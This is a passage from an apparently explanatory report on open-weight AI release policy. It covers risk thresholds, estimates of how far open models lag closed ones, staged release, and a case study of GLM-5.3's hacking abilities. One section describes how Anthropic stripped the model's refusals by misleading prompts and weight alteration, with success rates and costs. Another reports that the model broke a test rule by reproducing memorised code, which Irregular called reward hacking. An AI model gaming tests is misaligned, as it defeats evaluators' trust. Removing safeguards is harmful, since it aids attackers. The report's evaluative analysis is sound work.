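The limit could be an amount of risk, such as a yearly probability of a catastrophe, or an ability, such as guiding a novice through making a known pathogen. People ultimately care about risk, but estimates of it are so poor that Schuett, Williams and colleagues, in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, advise against deciding whether to deploy a model by comparing them with a risk threshold. They recommend that developers also use thresholds based on abilities and adequate safeguards.

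The main objection to an absolute limit is that it may block a release that adds no misuse risk in practice. If several models above the limit are already public, attackers will keep using them, while defenders and researchers lose the benefits of a new one. That loss is serious when the new model is safer, cheaper to study or better suited to defence than those already available. A developer could allow exceptions for such cases, but it should have to show that the release would add no risk, rather than assume so because the model's test scores are similar to those of public models.

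A fixed limit may also become too strict or too loose as society changes. In their framework for Z.ai, Tse and colleagues argue that the same model can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on how well society can withstand the harm at the time. For example, better screening of DNA orders might justify a higher limit in biology. They argue that limits should be lower for published weights than for hosted models, because the developer has fewer ways to reduce the risk after release.

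But a developer can also raise its limit for worse reasons. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to safety frameworks, describes a developer that had promised not to release a model with a high risk of contributing to a catastrophe. A later version of its framework allowed it to deploy such a model if safeguards reduced the risk to moderate. The developer disclosed this change in its log, so outsiders could at least see it. For open weights, the new rule would be much weaker than the old one unless the safeguards could survive tampering.

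### A cumulative account

Developers could also limit the combined increase from successive releases. In the 5 percent example, a limit of 1.5 times the starting level would allow eight releases and block the ninth, which would bring the level to 1.55 times the starting level.

The account should include expected harm as well as the highest test score. Ten releases could each add $3 million a year in expected harm by making attacks cheaper, without any of them raising the highest score. Someone reviewing each release alone would miss the total of $30 million a year. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed what the threshold for release should be.

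The total risk is difficult to estimate, but it can be done. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with the risk in a world where attackers don't use language models. Its estimates draw on the frequency of similar events, case studies and expert judgement. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to attacks such as ransomware against small businesses, then estimates how much the risk rises when all the attackers make full use of AI. Because the baseline excludes AI, the result includes the effects of every model so far. Working out how much one release added would require a second comparison.

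A cumulative limit can be unfair and hard to run. The ninth developer in the example is blocked for taking the same step as the first eight, and careless companies that publish early can use up the allowance before careful ones are ready. The increases in risk may also overlap, since an attacker with ten similar models is not ten times as dangerous as an attacker with one. An outside body would have to track the total and decide what counts toward it. Without one, each company could keep its own record, but it would have little reason to count risks that others had helped create.

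### A baseline fixed at a date

The simplest way to stop the baseline moving is to compare every model with what people could do at a fixed date, as OpenAI did with 2021. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template from an American organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests early 2024. Under the template, a developer may assume a model will not cause a catastrophe if it is less capable overall than the best models of that time, scores substantially lower than they did on tests of dangerous abilities, and has had no special training on chemical or biological data.

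*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers did not consistently say which they used. It recommends that they make their baseline clear and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

A fixed baseline date has the opposite weakness to a moving one. As time passes, nearly every new model will appear to add a lot of risk, including models that add nothing to those already public. By late 2026, METR's suggested date excludes almost any competitive new model. It therefore works better for exempting weak models from expensive testing than for limiting publication. Old baselines also become hard to reproduce. To measure how a novice would do with the tools of 2021, a tester has to keep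 that person away from AI, which is now built into search engines and much other software.

Fixed and moving baselines are most useful together. Comparing a model with an older, fixed baseline shows how far total risk has risen, while comparing it with today's open models shows how much risk its release would add. A developer could rely mainly on the comparison with today's models while its own models are well below an absolute threshold for severe harm, and require much stronger evidence before releasing a model near or above that threshold.

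### When an equally capable model adds risk

Even a model that is no more capable than existing ones can add risk if it lets more people carry out an attack. For example, skilled Photoshop users could already make the sexual images that Kapoor and colleagues studied, but open image models made this easy for people without that skill and ran on ordinary phones and laptops.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 groups can run a large open model privately, and each makes one attempt at an attack with a 10 percent chance of success. On average, two succeed. A developer then publishes a smaller model that is equally good at the task but runs on a laptop, and 400 less skilled people use it to attempt an attack. If 1 percent of them succeed, that adds four successful attacks, so the total rises from two to six even though the best available model is no better than before.

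Thinking Machines recognised this possibility when it assessed Inkling, and called the finding that a model does not advance dangerous abilities "important but not sufficient". OpenAI takes a similar view in its framework for choosing which risks to track. An outcome can count as new if existing tools could not achieve it at the same scale, at the same cost or when used by the same kind of attacker.

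Williams and colleagues give other reasons why a second model may not be redundant. Attackers may not know about the more dangerous model, or may find it harder to use, so a well-known developer's release could reach people who had overlooked an obscure one. Two models with different strengths may also be more useful together than either is alone.

How much a smaller or cheaper model adds to the risk depends on what was stopping attackers before. For scams and sexual images, cost and skill limit the number of attempts, so lowering either can greatly increase the harm. For biological weapons, laboratory skill and materials may be larger obstacles than access to a model, and a cheaper model would do less to remove them. Hardware is also a weaker barrier than it seems, because companies rent out access to large open models. A small model matters most to people who want to keep their activity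 out of those companies' records, but it also helps hospitals and small businesses that need to keep their data private. A developer comparing a new model with existing ones should therefore measure whether it can complete a harmful task and how much money, hardware and skill the task would require.

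## How soon open models catch up, and what staged release can do with the time

Each strong open-weight release raises the baseline for the next one, but a closed model has usually reached the same level first. The open-closed lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open model matching it. Most estimates from 2026 fall between two and seven months, depending on the ability and the method. During that time, people can get the new ability only from a provider that can monitor them, and defenders can prepare for when anyone can download it.

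### How researchers measure the lag

A researcher takes an open-weight model's score on some test, finds the first closed model that scored at least as high, and subtracts the release dates. The GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes this as a formula, which in slightly different notation is:

$$\text{lag} = D - T(S)$$

Here $D$ is the open model's release date, $S$ is its score, and $T(S)$ is the earliest date on which any closed model had a score of $S$ or more.

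In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) applied this method to an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind at release, and DeepSeek's R1 had been 130 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, which became the strongest American open-weight model on 1 December 2026, was 175 days behind.

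The lag grows by one day each day until a better open model comes out. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The average lag over several months will therefore usually be longer than the lag on release days.

If closed models improve quickly, an open model only three months behind may still be much weaker than the best model available. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the same index, 31 points above K3.1 Pro.

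### AISI's tests of hacking ability

In July 2026, AISI released its first public estimate of how far open models lag in hacking. It tested two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in two ways.

One set of tests had 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption. The easiest 18 needed a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 needed at least ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

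The other tests used simulated computer networks. In the main one, called The Last Ones, the model starts with a foothold in a company's network of about 20 machines and has to complete a 32-step attack. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens.

| Open model | Result on short tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
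| GLM-5.2 | Matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Matched Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Matched Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI concluded that open models were 4 to 7 months behind. In its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

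The open models were also cheaper. A full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro $0.28. An attacker could make about 70 attempts at the network attack with DeepSeek-V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, which might partly make up for its lower ability. But AISI used the developers' advertised API prices, and someone running a model privately would have to pay for the hardware.

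AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It also treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results, because there were fewer networks and a model that stalls partway through may lack a particular hacking skill or may be bad at following a long plan. The networks had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm.

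The apparent narrowing since 2025 also depends on only two recent models. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

### CAISI's assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, reached a similar estimate for GLM-5.2. It downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers and combined the results of many tests into one score. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains the method, which comes from the statistics of school exams. Each model has an ability $\theta$ and each task a difficulty $\delta$, and the chance that the model succeeds is:

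$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results together, so it can compare models evaluated on different tests. On its published scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. A model with a 50 percent chance at a task would have a 91 percent chance if it scored 400 points higher.

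By this measure, GLM-5.2 was similar in general ability to GPT-5.2, a closed model six months older, and in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, which is four months older. The hacking result agrees with AISI's result on short tasks.

GLM-5.2 was still far behind the best closed models. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks, it scored 21 percent, compared with 38 percent for Opus 4.8, 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57 percent for Mythos Preview.

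The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together while it was available only as a hosted model. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2 in this round of tests. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

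On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They did not convert these results into a lag in months, and their overall score for K3 was especially uncertain because it came from ExploitBench alone.

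Open models may catch up sooner at completing an attack once than at completing it reliably. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a test of long attacks on which every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models solved their first tasks in early 2026, and the open model Kimi K3 has since done the same, but the best closed models still succeed more consistently. Reliability matters less to an attacker who can try thousands of weak targets than to one who has a single chance at a well-defended target.

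### Why the estimates differ

How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on what counts as catching up. The research group Epoch AI measured the lag in general ability on each day from January to late May 2026. The lag averaged four months when an open model counted as caught up unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin, and six months when the open model had to score strictly higher. The average difference in ability was similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart.

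The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind in hacking. AISI's figure for the older GLM-5.2 was 4 months on short tasks. The two groups used different tests, so the lag hasn't necessarily grown, but Barry's result is a reason to doubt that it is steadily shrinking.

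Open models tend to do better on public tests than on private ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on a public test, deliberately or not. For example, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But on CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Opus 4.8 61 percent. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6.

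The age of a test matters too. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that one fixed set of benchmarks shouldn't be used for the whole history of AI, because every benchmark is a product of its era. CAISI's results show one way a fixed set can mislead. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent and Mythos Preview 93 percent. On that test alone, GLM-5.2 appeared to have almost caught up, but it was far behind on ExploitBench.

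Most estimates of the lag leave out models that a developer keeps to itself or gives only to selected partners, and counting them would make the lag longer. Raschka, for example, counts only publicly available closed models and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

| Estimate | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
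| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General | The best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 with strict matching |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 6 months at release |

Defenders should use an estimate of the lag for the kind of attack they expect, since the lag in general ability may not apply to it. They should also plan for the shorter end of the range, because preparing two months early usually does much less harm than preparing two months late.

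### Project Glasswing as a head start

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave trusted organisations early access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, is the clearest example of defenders using the time before open models catch up. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that participants found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Five months after the project began, the researchers wrote that malicious users could now get similarly capable models.

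Each of the 10,000 flaws has to be fixed before its discovery protects anyone. The software's maintainers have to confirm that the flaw is real, write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything else. They then have to distribute the fix, and users have to install it. AI can speed up some of this work, but maintainers of free software are often volunteers with little time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders find 100 flaws a week and maintainers can fix 40. After 20 weeks, defenders have found 2,000 flaws and maintainers have fixed 800. If an equally capable open model is released then, attackers can use it to look for the other 1,200. If defenders had found flaws twice as fast, maintainers would still have fixed only 800. In this case, paying for more maintainers would do more good than giving more people access to the model.

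A published security fix can help attackers before it reaches users, because it shows which part of the program was vulnerable. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet been delivered to users. Developers therefore need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

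Many organisations also react slowly. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI argues that a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Most hospitals would not have used Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws, so they benefit from a project like Glasswing mainly when their suppliers fix the software and the hospitals install the updates. AISI points to advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which has encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and use AI in their defences.

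### How staged release works

A developer that intends to publish its own model's weights can create a similar head start with a staged release. It widens access in steps and uses what it learns at each step to decide whether to take the next. Thinking Machines compares early access for defenders to the usual practice in computer security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a fix before making the flaw public.

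The table sets out five stages. Thinking Machines describes the purpose of most of them but has not set conditions for moving between them, so the last column gives conditions a developer could reasonably adopt.

| Stage | Evidence it provides | What could justify the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for selected defenders | Which flaws the model can find, and how long repairs take | Users have installed fixes for the most serious flaws, and repeat searches find few new ones |
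| Monitored hosted access for the public | How people try to misuse the model, and how often they succeed | Serious misuse is rare, even after allowing for cases the provider missed |
| Hosted fine-tuning | What customers can add to the model with their own data | Attempts to train up dangerous abilities stay below the developer's threshold |
| Access to the weights for vetted researchers | Whether safeguards survive tampering, and how dangerous the model could become | Independent worst-case tests leave an adequate safety margin |
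| Publication | How people use and alter the model in practice | The developer can apply the lessons only to its next model |

Hosted fine-tuning also lets defenders build tools. The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to make classifiers that check text against a safety policy. A developer could give vetted defenders access to hosted fine-tuning before offering it to everyone.

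The stages can follow different orders and can end without publication. Thinking Machines recommends choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each point, and reconsidering models it has held back as defences improve.

If logging deters attackers, as Saxe argues, they may wait for the weights, so a monitored trial with little misuse would be poor evidence of what will happen after publication. A trial with substantial misuse is more informative, because the misuse would probably get worse without monitoring.

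Short stages also limit what anyone can learn. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model for only 12 days before publishing the weights, less time than Anthropic needed to catch some of the campaigns in its threat report. With Kimi K3, the two government institutes published their preliminary assessment a week after hosted access began and four days before the weights were due, but Moonshot's hosting arrangements meant they could run only some of their tests. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

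Announcing a publication date in advance gives defenders a deadline. But the stages can affect the decision to publish only if the developer is willing to postpone that date when the results are bad.

Thinking Machines acknowledges it has not worked out what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, or how uncertainty should affect the decision. It also has not settled which changes in a model's ability or accessibility should pause a release, or how to measure whether society is ready for one. The company plans to publish a more detailed framework with criteria for access and for stopping.

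Readiness may be the hardest of these to measure. A developer could track the share of serious flaws maintainers have fixed, the time users take to install the fixes, and the number of new flaws defenders find when they run the model again. These figures would help the developer judge readiness for hacking, but would be of little use for biological attacks, where the defences include screening DNA orders and detecting outbreaks.

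The stages also have to fit into a few months if another developer is likely to publish a comparable model. Suppose a company gives each of the first four stages six weeks. It would reach publication after 24 weeks, but if the lag were four months, a competitor's open model would arrive during the third stage. The company could save time by running some stages at the same time, for example by letting vetted researchers study the weights while defenders use the hosted model. Shortening the defenders' stage would make less sense, since software maintainers need that time to finish repairs.

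## The release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026

Z.ai allowed less than two weeks to repair software flaws when it released GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 but said the public would have to wait two weeks for the weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting such flaws. In the meantime, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights.

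The delay did not settle whether Z.ai should have published the weights. Anthropic's researchers concluded in September that the release had significantly increased the hacking ability available to criminals. Critics of that view pointed out that nobody had publicly linked the model to a serious attack.

### The announcement

Axios reported that Z.ai had specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise hacking tasks. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, nevertheless calls the model's hacking ability "emergent", which makes it sound accidental, and says it developed faster than the company expected as training scaled up. Perhaps the company was surprised by how much the practice also helped the model exploit flaws, since the card reports the largest gains there.

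Z.ai had also tested the model on real software with Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security firms. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), which uses the company's Chinese name, reports 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 projects, including Android, Windows and macOS. It describes more than 1,000 of them as medium to high risk, while Axios describes more than 1,000 as high or critical. Axios also credits Z.ai's GLM models in general, so it is unclear how many GLM-5.3 found.

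The company used these results to present the release as helpful to defenders. It argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

### What Z.ai published, and when

Z.ai released the weights on 25 August, eleven days after the announcement, according to *GLM-5.3*, a review by the Italian IT company noze. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) repeats Z.ai's figure of two weeks, which would mean 28 August. The earlier date is probably right, because noze checked the model's Hugging Face page about a week later and noted that Z.ai had released the weights three days before its deadline.

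The main model has 753 billion weights. Z.ai also published a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, which has about 320 billion weights and is the source of that figure in some coverage. By 2 September, Flash had 441,348 downloads and the main model had 94,403.

Flash has the standard MIT licence, which permits almost any use. The main model's licence adds one condition, for companies that sell access to the model or let customers fine-tune it. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than 10 billion dollars in any twelve months, it must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The condition gives Z.ai some influence over the largest cloud companies, which can already monitor their customers, but none over a small host or a person running the model privately.

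### What the delay changed

Baptista and Chen list three protections that Z.ai said it had added: systems to screen risky requests, systems to monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is built into the weights that people downloaded.

It is hard to tell whether the partners' review improved that training. The model card documents the benchmarks down to the software versions, but doesn't mention the review, any weakness the partners found, or any change Z.ai made as a result. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the delay as a temporary guardrail, in contrast to OpenAI's and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their most capable hacking models.

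Defenders had eleven days of public warning, but that was very little time to fix more than 2,000 flaws, even if Z.ai had told some maintainers about them before the announcement.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A security flaw is a mistake that lets someone make a program do something its programmers did not intend. The first sign is often a crash, but many crashes turn out to be duplicates or harmless, and checking them takes work. *GLM-5.3* (noze, 2026), a post from the week before the weights came out, cites a study in which 759 crashes yielded only 9 confirmed, previously unknown flaws.

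An attacker who has found a real flaw still has to exploit it. This usually means working out what part of the computer's memory the flaw can read or change, getting round the protections software makers have added, and making the program run the attacker's own code. A defender can often fix a flaw without doing any of this. Finding flaws is therefore useful to both sides, but defenders should worry more about a large improvement in exploiting them.

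Z.ai's three main security benchmarks cover different parts of this process. In CyberGym, a model receives a program's code and a description of a known flaw, and must write an input that triggers it. ExploitBench, the test built on 41 known flaws in Chrome, gives credit for each milestone on the way to a complete exploit, according to the Kimi K3 assessment by NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI. ExploitGym has 869 tasks that test whether a model can produce a working attack.

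| Test | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, share of tasks solved | 84.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench, average progress | 54.4% | 24.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved within six hours | 130 | 39 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 narrowly beat both closed models on CyberGym, which led to headlines about a Chinese model overtaking its Western rivals. But CyberGym separates the models much less than the exploitation tests do, and even GLM-5.2 was within seven points of the closed models on it. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on both exploitation tests, but still solved fewer than half as many ExploitGym tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol.

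The ExploitGym comparison with Kimi K3 may have favored GLM-5.3. Z.ai calculated the six hours from each model's typical speed, which it put at 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for K3, but its wording is ambiguous. On one reading, GLM-5.3 could write almost three times as much before its time ran out, and so could try more approaches. noze reads the same note as giving the models equal numbers of tokens.

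Japan's AI Safety Institute later confirmed the general improvement. In its own tests, published on 30 October, it found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

### The outside tests

The table gives the main results from CAISI, Anthropic and the security company Irregular.

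| Tester | Test | What counted | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 17 September | ExploitBench | Milestones reached, best of three attempts | 61.1% | Best US result: 100% |
| CAISI, 17 September | ExploitGym | Best of three attempts | 9.4% | Best US result: 44.4% |
| Anthropic, 29 September | ExploitBench | Complete exploits only | 50 of 410 attempts | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
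| Anthropic, 29 September | 100 tasks in open-source software | Full control over what the program does next | 4% | Claude Mythos Preview: 6% |
| Irregular, October | 13 simulated attacks with several stages | Completing the attack at least once | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test |

CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but found it clearly weaker than the best American models. Anthropic's figures make it look almost as good as a model the company had considered too dangerous to release publicly. Vonk attributes the difference between the two assessments partly to scoring. CAISI gave partial credit and kept the best of three attempts, while Anthropic counted complete exploits across all attempts.

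The two assessments also compared GLM-5.3 with different models. CAISI used the best American results available in September, and Anthropic used its own model from April. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind, so one would expect it to roughly match Anthropic's model, which was announced a little over four months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. The difference of six exploits in 410 attempts could easily be chance.

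Although the ability was four months old, it was a large change for anyone relying on open models. When ExploitBench first tested Mythos Preview, the model produced complete exploits for 21 of the 41 flaws, Anthropic reported. Only one other model produced any, and it produced two with the help of proprietary software. On Anthropic's 100 open-source tasks, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero.

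Benchmarks of known flaws can't show whether a model would find new ones, so Anthropic's researchers also had GLM-5.3 look for flaws in a copy of a popular browser. In a day-long run that took less than an hour of a researcher's attention, it found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In another session, the smaller Flash model turned a known Chrome flaw into a working series of exploits in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. The run would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

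These sessions are stronger evidence of practical danger than the benchmark scores, but they involved expert researchers who knew which targets to choose and how to judge the results. Vonk's account doesn't give a success rate for repeated sessions. A novice might have done much worse with the same model.

### Irregular's simulated attacks

Irregular tested a different skill, using 13 scenarios based on real incidents. The scenarios require a model to choose a route through a network, carry out steps that depend on one another, and recover when an approach fails. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used its initial access to reach internal services, built alternative connections between machines, and wrote and repaired its own scripts. Irregular had not recorded a stronger result from an open-weight model.

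GPT-6 Astra completed a much larger share of its scenarios than GLM-5.3 did, according to *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. But the two sets of scenarios were not identical, and completing a scenario once does not show how often a model would succeed.

Irregular also looked at how GLM-5.3 got its answers in one set of tests, where the model had to find flaws that researchers had added to open-source programs. In about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used code it memorized in training. A model that has memorized the original program can look for what has changed instead of working out what is wrong. The test's rules allowed this, but it means the model might do worse on private code it has never seen.

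In a separate test, Irregular prohibited GLM-5.3 from writing out code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular called this reward hacking, in which a system gets the desired result by breaking a rule that the test depends on. This should worry a business that gives a model access to its systems, but it might matter less to an attacker, as long as the attack works.

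Memory could also inflate scores on other tests that use well-known open-source programs, including CyberGym and ExploitBench. Z.ai restricted internet access and removed the programs' version histories from CyberGym, but it could not remove what the model had already learned. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so memory may not change the models' ranking much. Memory cannot explain how GLM-5.3 found the previously unknown browser flaws, although familiarity with the code may have helped.

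### The cost of getting past the refusals

GLM-5.3 normally refuses an open request to attack a critical system. Anthropic tested three ways to get around these refusals in a simulated environment, with 50 attempts at each variant. A misleading prompt worked 64 percent of the time. A method that needs more control over the model's answers than Claude's API allows worked 92 percent of the time, and altering the weights worked every time.

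Altering the weights took Anthropic about 2,200 hours of processor time and cost roughly $4,400. The altered model refused between 2 and 12 percent of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90 percent, and did as well as before on science questions. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could make the same changes for about $1,200. Because other people posted modified versions online within days of the release, many attackers would not need to pay even that.

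Irregular tested the official version of GLM-5.3, which refused none of the offensive tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Whether the model refuses probably depends heavily on how a user describes the task, which is a serious weakness when attackers and legitimate security testers make similar requests.

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that the same methods did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. Only the misleading prompt allows a direct comparison of the models' refusals. Claude's customers can't use the other two methods, so the result doesn't show that Claude's refusals would withstand them if Anthropic published the weights.

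Anthropic also had a commercial interest in these findings, because it doesn't publish its own models' weights and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Anthropic's report ended by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. Vonk, who often argues for running models locally, notes that Anthropic left out Z.ai's two-week delay and described the model as having no meaningful safeguards. But other sources support the report's main technical conclusion. CAISI and Irregular also found unusually strong hacking ability for an open model, and NIST (2026) warned in July that users who run GLM-5.2 themselves can bypass its safeguards. Fasano and colleagues acknowledged that GLM-5.3's abilities could also help defenders.

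### What the absence of known attacks shows

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, replied to the warnings on 6 October, six weeks after the weights became public. He observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. At the end of October, AsiaOne and Pogorelec were still describing simulated attacks and reported no real ones using the model.

This is reasonable evidence against the most alarming prediction, that the release would quickly cause a wave of attacks too large to miss. It is much weaker evidence against quieter misuse. Investigators can sometimes recover an attacker's software or trace the servers involved, but they may not be able to tell which AI model wrote an exploit. A person running GLM-5.3 privately leaves no record with Z.ai, and victims may not discover a break-in for months.

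The value of the missing reports depends on how likely the public would be to hear of an attack. Suppose that before looking at the news, someone puts the chance that criminals have used the model in a serious attack at $p$. If they have, let $d$ be the chance that somebody has publicly identified both the attack and the model's part in it. After hearing of no such case, the chance that an attack has happened is:

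$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{no report}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

With invented values of 50 percent for $p$ and 10 percent for $d$, the chance falls only to 47 percent. If $d$ were 80 percent, it would fall to 17 percent. Six weeks after publication, 10 percent seems closer to the true value of $d$, especially for espionage, where the attacker tries to stay hidden. A ransomware victim knows about the attack but may never learn which tools the attacker used.

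Attackers may also have needed time to find suitable hardware, adapt the model and connect it to their other tools. The case for concern would weaken considerably if a year passed without an attributed attack and investigators had become much better at recognising the use of AI, but Lambert made the observation too early for either to have happened.

### What a pre-deployment commitment would have required

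Z.ai had no published safety framework that set out in advance how to handle a model like this. If it had promised to withhold the weights of any model able to build complete exploits for a major browser unless the safeguards survived tampering, it would have needed to test both the model's ability to build such exploits and the safeguards' resistance to tampering before publication.

GLM-5.3 would have met the first condition based on Anthropic's results, and Z.ai's own ExploitBench score should have prompted a closer look. Z.ai could also have run the second test during its delay. Anthropic needed about 2,200 processor-hours to remove the refusals, which is less than a day on 100 processors. Z.ai could have repeated that experiment, seen that the refusals failed, and kept the weights private.

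Z.ai could have kept a weaker commitment, such as a promise only to test the model and consult security partners, and still published on 25 August. Whether a limit on marginal risk would have blocked the release depends on the benchmark. GLM-5.3 scored 69 percent higher than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which would have exceeded the 5 percent limit in the earlier example. On CyberGym, it scored only about 1 percent higher than the August version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which would have been within the limit.

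OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity probably would not have stopped the release either. The threshold requires a capability that works across many well-protected systems. Anthropic's browser session came close to showing that capability on one system, but it does not show that GLM-5.3 could do the same across many.

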